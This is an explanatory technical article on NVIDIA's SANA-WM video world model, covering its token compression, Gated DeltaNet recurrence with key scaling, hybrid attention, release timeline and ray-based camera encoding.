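# SANA-WM: NVIDIA's open world model for minute-long video with camera control

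## What SANA-WM is and what a reader needs to know first

SANA-WM is a video model from NVIDIA. A user supplies one image, a written description of the scene and a camera path, and the model generates up to a minute of 720p video that begins at the image and follows the path. Zhu, Liu and colleagues published the method in *SANA-WM* on 14 May 2026. The generator has 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A second model, the refiner, has 17 billion parameters and can then sharpen the picture. According to SGLang's *SANA-WM*, a guide to running the model on SGLang's server software, the frames measure 704 by 1,280 pixels and play at 16 a second, so a full minute is 960 frames plus the starting image.

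SANA-WM comes in three variants, each of which runs on a single GPU. The bidirectional variant generates the whole clip at once, so every frame can draw on later frames as well as earlier ones. It gives the best picture, but the user has to fix the entire camera path before it starts. The autoregressive (AR) variant generates the clip in chunks, each of which depends only on what came before. The streaming variant is the AR variant after distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what a slower version produces in many. It generates video in chunks of 1.5 seconds by default, and the user can steer the camera while it runs.

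| Variant | How it generates a clip | Denoising steps | Public checkpoint |
| - | - | - | - |
| Bidirectional | All frames together | 60 | SANA-WM_bidirectional |
| Autoregressive (AR) | Chunk by chunk | 60 | SANA-WM_chunk_causal |
| Streaming | Chunk by chunk | 4 | SANA-WM_streaming |

Zhu and colleagues report scores for the AR variant in their main comparison and a 34-second generation time for the distilled variant in their abstract. NVIDIA first released the weights for the bidirectional variant, so neither the scores nor the generation time applies to the model that early users downloaded.

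### What "world model" means

An ordinary video generator turns a description into a clip, and the user has little control over what happens at any given second. A generative world model also takes a sequence of actions, and the frames must show each action when it happens. If the camera path turns left at second twelve, the view must turn left with it and show something plausible that was out of view until then.

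Other researchers use "world model" for models that don't generate images. A robot that plans ahead needs to compare the likely outcomes of its actions, and a short list of numbers describing its surroundings can be enough for that. A model of this kind predicts the next state from the current state and an action, using a fraction of the computation that video requires. Zhu and colleagues distinguish "generative simulators", which produce frames, from this work on planning and from a related line of work that learns abstract representations of video. SANA-WM is a generative simulator. It has no inventory of objects or map that a planning program could query, and the SANA-WM paper lists the lack of an explicit 3D scene memory among the model's limitations.

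People still disagree about what such a simulator is useful for. The authors have simulation for robotics and interactive environments in mind. In mjgil's Hacker News thread, *SANA-WM, a 2.6B open-source world model for 1-minute 720p video*, people suggested training robots in generated surroundings, planning by trying out actions in the simulator first, and building games. One commenter, ollin, was fairly hopeful about these uses but knew of no world-model product that earned meaningful revenue. Another, notnullorvoid, thought the demo clips showed too little physical consistency for robot simulation. That judgement is based on a few videos, but the paper's results can't confirm or refute it because its tests cover camera accuracy, picture quality, consistency and speed, but not physics.

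### From noise to video

SANA-WM starts from random noise and removes it in steps. To train a model of this kind, researchers take a real video x₀, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

Here t runs from 0, the clean video, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the conditions (in SANA-WM, the first frame, the text and the camera path), and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the video towards the noise. To generate a clip, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted direction until t reaches 0. This method is called flow matching. It belongs to the family of diffusion models, which all learn to undo noise but differ in how they mix it in and what the network predicts. Each denoising step requires at least one full pass through the network, so cutting 60 steps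 to 4 makes generation much faster.

The x₀ in the formula is a compressed version of the video, because working on raw pixels would take far too much computation. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses the video and later turns the result back into pictures. SANA-WM borrows its VAE from LTX-2, an existing video model. This VAE merges eight consecutive frames into one latent frame and shrinks height and width by a factor of 32 each, so a latent frame is a grid of 22 by 40 cells with 128 numbers in each cell. This reduces the roughly 21.6 million numbers in eight full-colour frames to about 113,000, a factor of 192. The first frame of a clip gets its own latent frame, so a 321-frame clip, the length in NVIDIA's examples, becomes 41 latent frames, and a minute of video becomes 121.

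Each cell of a latent frame is a token, the unit on which the main network operates. That network is a transformer: a stack of blocks (20 in SANA-WM) through which all the tokens pass, and in which each token takes in information from others. The standard mechanism for the exchange is softmax attention. From every token i the network computes three lists of numbers, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, and turns the results into weights

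wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all tokens. The output for token i is the average of all the values vⱼ under these weights. A token that shows the edge of a doorway can in this way draw directly on the tokens that showed the same doorway forty seconds earlier. In the bidirectional variant it can also draw on tokens from later in the clip; in the AR variant, later chunks are out of reach. SANA-WM keeps softmax attention in five of its 20 blocks and uses a cheaper recurrent mechanism, Gated DeltaNet, in the other fifteen.

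### Camera paths and actions

A camera path gives the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, for every frame. Position and orientation take three numbers each, so a pose has six degrees of freedom (6-DoF). The model receives each pose as a four-by-four matrix that combines rotation and position, along with the camera's intrinsics. These are the focal lengths and the centre of the image, which together determine how wide a view the lens takes in.

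The software also accepts keyboard letters, so users don't have to write hundreds of matrices by hand. NVlabs' *SANA-WM*, the guide from the NVIDIA research group that maintains the code, explains the notation. The keys w, a, s and d move the camera forward, left, back and right, while i and k tilt it up and down, and j and l turn it left and right. The string "w-80,jw-40" moves the camera forward for 80 frames, or five seconds, then moves it forward while turning it left for 40 frames. At the default 1.2 degrees per frame, the camera turns 48 degrees. No key raises the camera or rolls it sideways, so users have to supply matrices for those movements.

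In SANA-WM, an "action" is only a camera movement, and all the keys move the camera. In games and robotics, an action usually changes something in the world, but SANA-WM has no command to open a door, pick up a cup or push a chair. The text prompt can describe a street with people in it, and they may walk about in the video, but the user cannot direct them from moment to moment. The live interface that SGLang documents also accepts only camera moves from the user during generation. Zhu and colleagues leave controls for robot actions, or for dragging chosen points through the scene, to future work.

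### Why a minute is hard

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of computation. A five-second clip of 81 frames becomes 11 latent frames of 880 cells each, or 9,680 tokens. A one-minute video becomes 106,480 tokens, eleven times as many. Softmax attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons rises by a factor of 121, to more than eleven billion each time a single attention operation runs. Memory is also a problem, because a model that generates in sequence has to store the keys and values of everything it has already produced.

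Errors also accumulate in an AR model, because it builds each chunk on frames it generated itself. If a wall comes out slightly too smooth in one chunk, that wall becomes part of the input for the next, and the network may smooth it further. Viewers won't notice this over five seconds, but over sixty the colours can shift and the geometry can lose definition. A model trained only on clean footage has not been trained to correct its own errors. The bidirectional variant denoises all the frames together, so it doesn't build a clip from its own earlier output, but it still has to keep a far longer stretch of video coherent than most video models attempt.

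The third difficulty is that places have to look the same when the camera comes back to them. On Hacker News, AshleyGrant gave the example of a player in *Red Dead Redemption 2* who rides from the town of Saint Denis to the town of Valentine and finds that Valentine is gone, or is a different town half a mile away. Two people replied that the same prompt with the same random seed always gives the same output. That is true, and it lets a designer replay a recorded clip, but a player who takes a different road back supplies a different camera path, and the seed doesn't make the new frames match the old ones. hackinthebochs came closer to an answer by imagining a conventional program that keeps track of the world while a diffusion model draws it. SANA-WM doesn't work that way. Anything it retains about a place is in the internal state of its attention layers, which isn't guaranteed to preserve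 how the place looked.

Zhu and colleagues stress that SANA-WM is "natively" trained for minute-long video, meaning that the last part of its training uses clips of 961 frames. It would take less compute to use a model trained on short clips as the teacher for one that runs longer. They stress native training because they think such a teacher gives little guidance on keeping a scene stable, or on following a path, over a whole minute. Their objection is reasonable, since a camera seldom has time to leave a room and return to it in a five-second clip.

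### From SANA to SANA-WM

The name comes from a family of models built to run with little compute. SANA appeared in October 2024 and made still images of up to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. NVlabs' *SANA* (2024) describes two ideas that carried over to its successors: an autoencoder that shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 32 instead of the usual 8, and linear attention, which replaces softmax attention and needs compute only in proportion to the number of tokens. The team released SANA-Video, a model for five-second clips, on 27 October 2025. *SANA-Video*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, also describes minute-long generation, and on 9 December 2025 the team released LongSANA, which generates minute-long videos at 27 frames a second. A 720p SANA-Video followed in March 2026. It used the LTX VAE and could pass its output to the LTX-2 refiner, two large parts of SANA-WM. SANA-WM starts from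 the trained SANA-Video model, changes the attention layers, extends training to full-minute clips and adds camera control.

### What NVIDIA released, and when

The SANA-WM paper came out on 14 May 2026, before the model's weights. Two or three days later, trunkiedozer, a commenter on the Hacker News thread, complained that a model isn't open source until somebody releases it and called SANA-WM "baitware". That complaint was out of date by 19 May, by which time the bidirectional weights were online at *SANA-WM (Bidirectional)*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The page belongs to Efficient Large Model, the name under which researchers from NVIDIA and MIT publish their models there.

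The code may have lagged behind the weights. On that page's discussion board, the user Jz202408 reported that the script named in the instructions did not exist. NVIDIA may not yet have added it to the public repository, or the user may have had an old copy. Any gap was short, because the repository's news list, in the copy that GitPedia's *Sana* made on 18 June, dates the release of SANA-WM to May, without a day.

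That first release contained only the bidirectional variant, and NVlabs promised more. The AR and streaming checkpoints followed, and Efficient Large Model now lists all three. Their exact release dates are harder to establish, because the news list of 18 June still had a single entry for SANA-WM and no mention of a streaming checkpoint. On 7 June, team member lawrence-cj (2026) proposed adding the model to the widely used Diffusers library in *Add SANA-WM camera-controlled image-to-video pipeline*, which also covered the bidirectional weights. Reports from the first weeks after publication are therefore most likely about that variant, whatever they call it.

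SANA-WM's generator appears to have 2.6 billion parameters, as the paper states, although the released weights file has "1600m" in its name and lawrence-cj gives the size as 1.6 billion. The file takes up 10 gigabytes, which is about right for 2.6 billion parameters at four bytes each, whereas 1.6 billion would take up only 6.4 gigabytes. The "1600m" is probably left over from the 1.6-billion-parameter SANA image model.

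The other label is "streaming", which appears in the names of two separate models. SANA-WM_streaming generates a scene from a single image. SANA-Streaming, which the same team released in June 2026, edits existing video, as the settings in NVlabs' *SANA-Streaming* show. It has the same frame size, frame rate and four-step sampling as SANA-WM.

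## Fitting a minute of video into memory

SANA-WM's generator processes a one-minute clip as 106,480 tokens, and two design choices let a single GPU handle them. Zhu and colleagues chose a VAE that reduces the token count by compressing video unusually heavily. They also replaced softmax attention in 15 of the 20 blocks with a recurrence whose memory stays the same size however long the clip is. On five-second clips, all of the measured speed-up comes from the VAE. The recurrence becomes useful at full length, and it needs careful scaling to stay stable.

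### Counting tokens

Engineers often call the VAE a tokenizer because it determines how many tokens the transformer receives. With the LTX-2 VAE, a one-minute clip comes to 121 latent frames of 22 by 40 tokens, or 106,480 tokens. For its 480p clips, SANA-Video used the VAE from the open video model Wan 2.1. That VAE merges only four frames at a time and shrinks each side by 8. The transformer then groups the cells two by two, so a token covers 16 by 16 pixels. The same one-minute clip would come to 241 latent frames of 44 by 80 tokens, or 848,320 tokens. That is about eight times SANA-WM's count, which matches the factor of 8.0 that Zhu and colleagues give. Chen and colleagues put a five-second 720p clip in Wan's 14-billion-parameter model at over 75,000 tokens, so SANA-WM handles a clip twelve times as long with about 40% more tokens.

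The saving is smaller when counted in numbers instead of tokens. A Wan token starts out as 64 numbers and an LTX-2 token as 128, so the compressed clip shrinks by a factor of four. Each LTX-2 token also represents eight times as much video, a block of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames. The two formats need different input and output layers, so Zhu and colleagues had to replace those layers in the transformer and fine-tune the whole model on the new tokens.

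### What softmax attention would store

Attention runs in 20 parallel heads in each SANA-WM block. Every head has its own query, key and value for each token, and each of these is a list of D = 112 numbers, so a token's keys take up 2,240 numbers per block and its values another 2,240. An AR model with softmax attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a store known as the KV cache. If all 20 blocks used softmax attention, then at 16 bits (two bytes) per number the cache at the end of the minute would hold

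106,480 tokens × 2,240 numbers × 2 × 20 blocks × 2 bytes ≈ 19 GB

A head with Gated DeltaNet (GDN) stores one 112-by-112 matrix, whether the clip lasts five seconds or sixty. Across 20 blocks with 20 heads each, these matrices take up about 10 MB, some 1,900 times less.

A measurement on the earlier model, SANA-Video, supports this calculation. Chen and colleagues plotted the memory it needs at 480 by 832 pixels. With linear attention, memory use stayed at 7.2 GB for every length. With full attention, it rose from 15 GB for a one-second clip to 76 GB for a minute, or roughly 1 GB per second of video, and the GPU ran out of memory at 65 seconds. The formula above gives 1.1 GB per second for Wan tokens at that resolution, assuming the same network width.

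*HLA-WM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which modifies SANA-WM to store a summary of every past chunk, provides another check. Its summaries take up 2.15 GiB at 60 seconds, which the paper puts at a twelfth of a full KV cache, implying a full cache of about 26 GiB. The 19 GB estimate covers only the main attention. Caching the camera branch's separate keys and values as well would bring the total to 38 GB, so 26 GiB is at least in the right range. The 10 MB estimate for the recurrent state is also a little low, because it omits the camera branch's GDN state and a few smaller states in the code. None of these states grows with the clip's length.

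The cache is a problem only for the AR variant. The bidirectional variant runs the whole clip through one block at a time and can discard each block's keys and values before starting the next, so it never needs more than about 1 GB for them. The recurrence reduces its computation instead. Softmax attention over N tokens takes work proportional to N² × D, while linear attention takes work proportional to N × D². The ratio between them is N/D, which is about 950 for a minute of video.

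### Linear attention: a running sum

Softmax attention needs all the old keys because of the exponential in its weights. There is no way to split exp(q·k) into one part that depends on the query and another that depends on the key, so each new query has to go through every stored key again. SANA-Video's linear attention replaces the exponential with a plain product, φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Leaving out a denominator, the output for token i becomes

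oᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ (φ(kⱼ)·φ(qᵢ)) = (Σⱼ vⱼφ(kⱼ)ᵀ) φ(qᵢ)

The bracket on the right no longer contains the query. Each term vⱼφ(kⱼ)ᵀ is a table of 112 by 112 numbers, every number of the value times every number of the key, and the sum of a hundred thousand such tables is still 112 by 112. Once a token's table is in the sum, the program can throw its key and value away. The AR version of SANA-Video can therefore carry a state S from one latent frame t to the next:

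Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + Vₜφ(Kₜ)ᵀ

Oₜ = Sₜφ(Qₜ)

Here Qₜ, Kₜ and Vₜ are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of one latent frame, with a column for each token. The full formula also divides each output by the query times the running sum of all keys, which makes the output a weighted average. SANA-Video rotates queries and keys to mark their position in the clip, and after the rotation this divisor can be zero. Chen and colleagues solved this by leaving the rotation out of either the key or the query when they compute the divisor.

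The more serious problem for long clips is that the sum never reduces the weight of old frames, so a frame from two seconds in counts as much as one from 58 seconds in. If every frame contributes about equally, the newest one makes up half of the state at the second frame and less than a hundredth at the last. Dividing by the keys keeps the output at a sensible size but doesn't change these proportions. Zhu and colleagues found that over a minute the growing state makes the video drift and training unstable.

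Linear attention's matrix can also hold only a limited number of key-value pairs without mixing them up, as Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks*, the paper that introduced GDN. The limit is the number of keys that can all be at right angles to one another. This is 112 for a SANA-WM head, and the first latent frame alone adds 880 keys. When two keys overlap, a query for the first returns its value plus a share of the other's. Keys that have gone through ReLU contain no negative numbers, so any two of them overlap unless their non-zero entries are in entirely different places.

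### Gated DeltaNet: forgetting and correcting

GDN keeps the matrix and changes how the network writes to it. For a single token i, with a key kᵢ of length 1, the rule is

Sᵢ = γᵢSᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ(vᵢ − γᵢSᵢ₋₁kᵢ)kᵢᵀ

The decay gate γᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, first shrinks everything in the state. The shrunken state then returns the value γᵢSᵢ₋₁kᵢ for the new key kᵢ. The rule subtracts this from the new value vᵢ to get the error, and writes back only the error multiplied by the update gate βᵢ, also between 0 and 1. The network computes both gates from its input, so it can learn when to forget and how strongly to overwrite.

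Suppose the state returns 10 for some key, and a new token arrives with the same key and the value 14. Linear attention would add them to get 24, before its division. GDN without decay would return 12 if β is 0.5, and 14 if β is 1. Values stored under keys at right angles to this one don't change. Yang and colleagues also describe the correction as a gradient descent step on the squared error ½‖Sk − v‖². On that reading, the state is a small linear model that keeps training while the network runs.

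They combined the two gates because each covers a weakness of the other. Decay alone forgets everything at the same rate, including what the model still needs. The correction alone, known as the delta rule, changes one association at a time and has no quick way to clear out an old scene. They tested this on language models of 1.3 billion parameters, which had to retrieve a single item from a long text:

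| Model | Decay | Delta rule | Pass-key, 8,000 tokens | Number, 4,000 tokens |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| DeltaNet | No | Yes | 98.8 | 18.6 |
| Mamba2 | Yes | No | 30.4 | 56.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | Yes | 91.8 | 92.2 |

GDN is the only one of the three that does well on both. But it still has limited room. When the text in the number test doubled to 8,000 tokens, GDN's score dropped from 92.2 to 29.6.

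*One Minute Video Generation* (Dalal et al., 2025) provides some evidence from video too. It compared several kinds of layer at roughly 100,000 tokens, or 18 seconds of video in its model. GDN had the best overall rating. Local attention, which covers only a window of nearby tokens, had the worst and was particularly weak at keeping a scene consistent. SANA-WM's VAE fits a whole minute into about the same number of tokens, so its recurrence runs at a length where GDN had already done well.

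### One step per latent frame

A language model receives its tokens in order, and standard GDN updates its state once for each. The 880 tokens of a latent frame have no natural order, and 106,480 updates in a row would be slow on a GPU, which is fast only when it can do many things at once. SANA-WM therefore takes a whole latent frame per step. All 880 tokens compute their corrections from the same old state, and the program adds them up:

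Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁ + Σₛ βₜ,ₛ(vₜ,ₛ − γₜSₜ₋₁kₜ,ₛ)kₜ,ₛᵀ

The index s runs over the tokens of frame t. Collecting everything that contains the old state gives the form in the SANA-WM paper:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Mₜ + Uₜ

Mₜ = γₜ(I − KₜβₜKₜᵀ)

Uₜ = VₜβₜKₜᵀ

Oₜ = SₜQₜ

| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
| - | - | - |
| Sₜ | 112 × 112 | State of one head after latent frame t |
| Mₜ | 112 × 112 | Transition: what happens to the old state |
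| Uₜ | 112 × 112 | New content that frame t writes |
| Qₜ, Kₜ, Vₜ | 112 × 880 | Queries, keys and values, one column per token |
| γₜ | One number | Decay gate for the whole frame |
| βₜ | 880 × 880 | Update gates of the tokens, on the diagonal |
| I | 112 × 112 | Identity matrix, which changes nothing |
| Oₜ | 112 × 880 | Output, one column per token |

A minute of video now takes 121 steps. The model computes each token's output from the state after the update, so the output can also include information from the other tokens in the same frame.

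SANA-WM uses a single decay gate per frame, so the whole frame fades together. Decay at every token would make forgetting depend on where something is in the picture, as Xia, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *LOCI*, another world model with a recurrent memory. With a decay of 0.999 per token, the top left corner of a frame would lose almost 60% of its strength by the time the program reached the bottom right, although the camera recorded both at the same instant. *LOCI* applies decay even less often than SANA-WM, once per chunk of five latent frames, but lets the tokens write to memory one after another.

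### Why the keys need scaling

Adding up corrections that were computed independently can increase the error. Suppose a frame shows a blank wall, so that all 880 tokens have the same value and the same key of length 1, and every β is 1. Each token's correction is enough to remove the whole error, so adding all 880 makes the error 879 times as large, with the opposite sign. The next frame of the same wall multiplies it by 879 again.

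Zhu and colleagues remove the problem by shrinking the keys, and the size of the shrinkage follows from the transition matrix Mₜ. Write K̄ₜ for the keys before any scaling, and let Aₜ = K̄ₜβₜK̄ₜᵀ, so that the unscaled transition is γₜ(I − Aₜ). Along each of its 112 principal directions, Aₜ stretches a vector by some factor λ, an eigenvalue. The transition therefore multiplies the old state along that direction by γₜ(1 − λ). This can't enlarge anything as long as λ lies between 0 and 2. No λ can be negative, because Aₜ is a sum of terms βkkᵀ with β at least 0. For the upper limit one can use the fact that all the λ together add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal:

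tr(Aₜ) = Σₛ βₜ,ₛ‖k̄ₜ,ₛ‖²

SANA-WM normalises each key so that the average of its squared entries is 1, which gives a squared length of D = 112. It then applies ReLU, which can only shorten the key. No β exceeds 1. With S = 880 tokens in a frame (S without an index is this count; Sₜ is the state), the trace can therefore approach

D × S = 112 × 880 = 98,560

When the keys all point the same way, as with the blank wall, nearly the whole trace falls on a single λ, which is then far above 2. The remedy is to divide every key by √(D·S), about 314:

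Kₜ = K̄ₜ/√(D·S)

Aₜ contains each key twice, so the division shrinks Aₜ by a factor of 98,560. The trace is now at most 1, every λ lies between 0 and 1, and Mₜ scales what it multiplies by at most γₜ, which is itself at most 1. Each frame still adds new content through Uₜ, but old content can no longer grow from one frame to the next.

Ordinary GDN scales keys by 1/√D, which gives each key a length of at most 1. That is enough for one token per step, when the only λ above zero is at most β. With 880 tokens per step, however, the trace can still reach 880. Zhu and colleagues trained three models that differed only in key scaling, using 81-frame clips and GDN in every block. The model with no scaling produced NaN ("not a number", the result of a failed calculation) at training step 1. The model with 1/√D got as far as step 16. Only the model with 1/√(D·S) trained normally.

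The order of the failures is consistent with the worst-case growth. An 81-frame clip has 11 latent frames, so the first frame's content goes through ten transitions. Without scaling, it could grow by a factor of up to 98,559¹⁰, or about 10⁵⁰, which exceeds the 16-bit training format's maximum of about 3 × 10³⁸. With 1/√D scaling, the worst case is about 3 × 10²⁹, which is within the format's range but still large enough to ruin training. Actual growth would be smaller than either figure because real keys won't all line up and the gates are usually below 1.

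Because of this scaling, SANA-WM's rule corrects old content more strongly for what is common in a frame than for what is rare. *Video DeltaNet* (Xi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of this correction in two extreme cases. If all the tokens in a frame share a key, their joint correction has strength β, the same as a single token's in ordinary GDN. If a token's key has nothing in common with the others, its correction has strength β/880. An object that fills only one cell would then replace about 13% of the old value under its key in a minute, even with β at 1. Most tokens are probably somewhere in between, since neighbouring patches of a picture tend to look alike and 880 keys can't all be completely unlike one another in a space of 112 dimensions.

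Xi and colleagues propose another update, which needs no scaling by frame size. They look for the new state that stays close to the decayed old one and at the same time fits all the key-value pairs of the frame. The solution, for keys of length 1, is

Sₜ = (S̄ₜ + Bₜ)(I + Aₜ)⁻¹

where S̄ₜ is the decayed old state, and Aₜ and Bₜ are the sums of βkkᵀ and βvkᵀ over the frame's tokens. The inverse multiplies the old state by 1/(1 + λ) in each direction, which is never more than 1, whatever the keys. With β at 1, a lone key gets a correction of strength 0.5 instead of 1/880, and a key shared by all 880 tokens gets one of almost 1.

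This seems better in theory, but the measured difference is small. Xi and colleagues tried both rules in a converted version of MiniMax H3, a large video model, on 103 prompts for 14-second clips. Their own update scored higher on five of eight quality measures, the SANA-WM rule on two, and they tied on one. The largest gap was 90.11 against 89.42, on a measure of technical picture quality. That model keeps softmax attention over nearby frames in the same layers, which may compensate for a weak recurrence. The experiment shows that the scaling does little harm to picture quality, but not how it affects scene memory, because none of the eight measures tests whether a place looks the same when the camera returns.

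*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) revises the rule by splitting β into separate gates for erasing and writing, and by giving the decay a separate value for each channel of the key. SANA-WM uses the older version, in which one number per token sets both how much of the old value is erased and how much of the new one is written.

### Scanning forwards and backwards

A recurrence that runs from the first frame to the last gives each frame information only from itself and earlier frames. SANA-WM's bidirectional variant also runs the recurrence from the last frame to the first and adds the two outputs. If the last frame is 120, frame 60 uses one state built from frames 0 to 60 and another built from frames 120 down to 60.

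The AR variant can't run the backward scan over the whole clip, because later chunks don't exist yet when it generates an earlier one. It runs the forward scan continuously from the beginning of the clip but restarts the backward scan at each chunk boundary. With three latent frames per chunk, the default in SGLang's guide, the first frame of a chunk can draw on the next two, while the third can't use any later frames. The backward state isn't needed once the chunk is complete, so for the long-range memory in its GDN blocks, the program needs to carry over only the forward state, which stays at the same few megabytes throughout the clip.

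### Why every fourth block keeps softmax attention

A state of fixed size inevitably loses some information. Xia and colleagues note that merging observations into it can erase details of a particular scene that stored keys and values would have preserved, and Chen, Chen and colleagues have measured how quickly SANA-WM's state loses information. Linear attention also focuses less on local detail. When Chen and colleagues compared attention maps, SANA-Video's was much denser than that of Wan 2.1, so they added convolutions, which mix neighbouring cells, to compensate.

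SANA-WM addresses this by using ordinary softmax attention in every fourth block. Counting from zero, these are blocks 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, with block 19 being the last in the network. In a softmax block, a token can retrieve information exactly from any other token it has access to, at any distance. The GDN blocks in between carry information from frame to frame using little memory and compute. Language models had already used this layout, and the SANA-Streaming paper from NVlabs cites Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next as precedents. Yang and colleagues had also built hybrids of GDN and sliding-window attention in 2024.

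The team made the hybrid by training a model with GDN in every block, then switching every fourth block to softmax attention and fine-tuning. The layers that compute queries, keys and values, and the layer that processes the output, kept their trained weights. In the AR variant, each softmax block adds almost 1 GB of cache by the end of the minute, for the main attention alone.

### What the tests show at five and sixty seconds

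Zhu and colleagues tested the new VAE and the new attention on five-second clips, using the same data and settings for each version. The score comes from VBench-I2V, a standard test for image-to-video models, and the times are for one denoising step on one H100.

| Version | Attention | VAE and picture size | Time per step | Peak memory | Total score |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| SANA-Video | Linear | Wan 2.1, 480p | 1,266.6 ms | 8.90 GiB | 0.8378 |
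| With the LTX-2 VAE | Linear | LTX-2, 720p | 371.7 ms | 5.40 GiB | 0.8390 |
| With hybrid attention | GDN and softmax | LTX-2, 720p | 433.2 ms | 5.68 GiB | 0.8530 |

The new VAE made each step 3.4 times as fast, even though the video had more than twice as many pixels per frame. The drop in token count explains the speedup almost exactly. An 81-frame clip takes 32,760 tokens with the Wan VAE at 480 by 832 pixels and 9,680 with the LTX-2 VAE at 720p, which is 3.4 times fewer. The total quality score hardly changed, so the paper's term "quality-neutral" is accurate on average. However, the camera motion score fell from 0.4755 to 0.3942 and the aesthetic quality score from 0.5738 to 0.5395, while imaging quality and background consistency rose.

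Hybrid attention raised the total score by 0.014 and made each step 17% slower. The gain came mainly from clips keeping closer to the starting image and holding their subject steadier. The camera motion score recovered only part of what it had lost, and the score for the amount of movement fell from 0.9902 to 0.9602. The table has no row between linear attention and the mixture of GDN and softmax, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better recurrence and how much from the five softmax blocks.

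Five seconds is also too short to show the benefit of the recurrence. Softmax attention is still manageable at that length, and the 17% is a poor guide to its overhead at a minute, when the five blocks make 121 times as many comparisons. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues timed a single step of the AR model on an H100 at increasing video lengths. The step time grew slowly in the versions with recurrent or linear attention, but the version with softmax attention in all 20 blocks ran out of memory at 60 seconds.

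An H100 has 80 GB, so the 19 GB estimated above can't have filled it alone. Keys and values for the camera branch would bring the cache to 38 GB. Guidance, a common technique that runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, can double that to 76 GB, not counting the weights and working memory. Whatever the exact breakdown in that test, a cache that grows with the clip will eventually exhaust any GPU. The hybrid only postpones this, because its five softmax blocks still store about 4.8 GB of keys and values for the main attention over a minute, hundreds of times as much as the fifteen GDN blocks hold. The streaming variant stops this growth by restricting its softmax blocks to the first latent frame and a window of recent ones.

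## Making the camera follow a given path

The compression that makes a minute of video practical to generate also makes the camera harder to control. A one-minute path contains 961 poses, one for every video frame, but the transformer works on only 121 latent frames. These are eight video frames, or half a second, apart. With one pose per latent frame, the model would not receive the other 840 poses.

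How much this matters depends on how the camera moves. At the default keyboard speed in NVlabs' guide, 1.2 degrees per frame, the camera turns 9.6 degrees from one latent frame to the next. With a 90-degree horizontal field of view, that shifts the center of the picture by 108 pixels, more than the width of three tokens. The model can fill in a steady turn from the poses at its two ends, but not a jerk left and back within the half second between latent frames, because those two poses would be the same if the camera had stood still.

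Zhu and colleagues therefore feed the path into every block in two ways. A coarse branch receives one pose per latent frame and builds the camera geometry into attention. A fine branch receives all eight poses and adds them to the tokens.

### A ray for every token

The coarse branch uses Unified Camera Positional Encoding (UCPE), which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Unified Camera Positional Encoding for Controlled Video Generation*. Every point in a picture corresponds to a ray, a line of sight that leaves the camera in a particular direction. For a pixel in column u and row v, the direction relative to the camera is

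d_cam = norm((u − cₓ)/fₓ, (v − c_y)/f_y, 1)

where fₓ and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels, cₓ and c_y give the centre of the image, and "norm" scales the result to length 1. The three axes point right, down and forward. On a frame 1,280 pixels wide with a focal length of 640, the ray at the right edge points 45 degrees to the right. Doubling the focal length narrows the view, and the same pixel's ray then points only 27 degrees to the right. The pose, with rotation R and camera centre o, places the ray in the world: it starts at o and points along d = R·d_cam.

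UCPE then gives each ray a coordinate system of its own. Its forward axis z is the ray itself, and the other two follow from the camera's vertical axis a:

z = d

x = norm(a × z)

y = z × x

The × sign is the cross product, which gives a vector perpendicular to both inputs. These axes match the camera's own at the centre of the image and turn outwards with the rays towards the edges. Together with the camera centre, they define a four-by-four matrix D that converts world coordinates into the ray's local coordinates. A latent frame has 880 tokens and therefore 880 of these matrices, which share a camera centre but differ in direction.

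*Cameras as Relative Positional Encoding* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an alternative, PRoPE (projective positional encoding), which combines the camera's pose and intrinsics in one projection matrix per image. That works for ordinary lenses but can't describe a fisheye lens, which bends straight lines. UCPE can describe both because it needs only a ray for each token. SANA-WM doesn't use this advantage, because its software accepts focal lengths and an image centre but no distortion parameters. SGLang's guide labels the model's camera control "UCPE + PRoPE", but the SANA-WM paper's formulas contain only UCPE, and PRoPE appears there as a rival method.

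UCPE also has an optional part that sets the camera's tilt relative to gravity. Zhang and colleagues needed it because they generated video from text alone, and nothing else fixed the horizon. SANA-WM's formulas don't include it, and the starting image already shows which way is up.

### Attention based on relative geometry

The camera branch computes a query, a key and a value for each token and splits each of these lists in two. One part receives the standard rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers by angles that depend on the token's place in the clip. The other part is for geometry, and there the branch applies the token's matrix to groups of four numbers. Zhang and colleagues divide the list evenly, which for SANA-WM's 112-number heads would mean 14 such groups. In the geometric part,

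q̃ᵢ = Dᵢᵀqᵢ

k̃ⱼ = Dⱼ⁻¹kⱼ

ṽⱼ = Dⱼ⁻¹vⱼ

When attention compares the query of token i with the key of token j, the two matrices combine:

q̃ᵢ·k̃ⱼ = qᵢᵀDᵢDⱼ⁻¹kⱼ

The product DᵢDⱼ⁻¹ converts ray j's local coordinates into ray i's. World coordinates cancel out, leaving only the position and direction of one ray relative to the other. The branch also multiplies its output by Dᵢ, so the values token i receives from token j are converted in the same way.

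Suppose the camera stands at (1, 0, 0), looks along (0, 0, 1) and slides 0.1 to the right, to (1.1, 0, 0). For the two tokens at the centre of the image, the combined matrix is a sideways shift of 0.1. If the map's origin moves so that every x coordinate grows by 5, the camera slides from (6, 0, 0) to (6.1, 0, 0), but the combined matrix stays the same. The network therefore doesn't have to learn separately what a small sideways step looks like at every place on the map.

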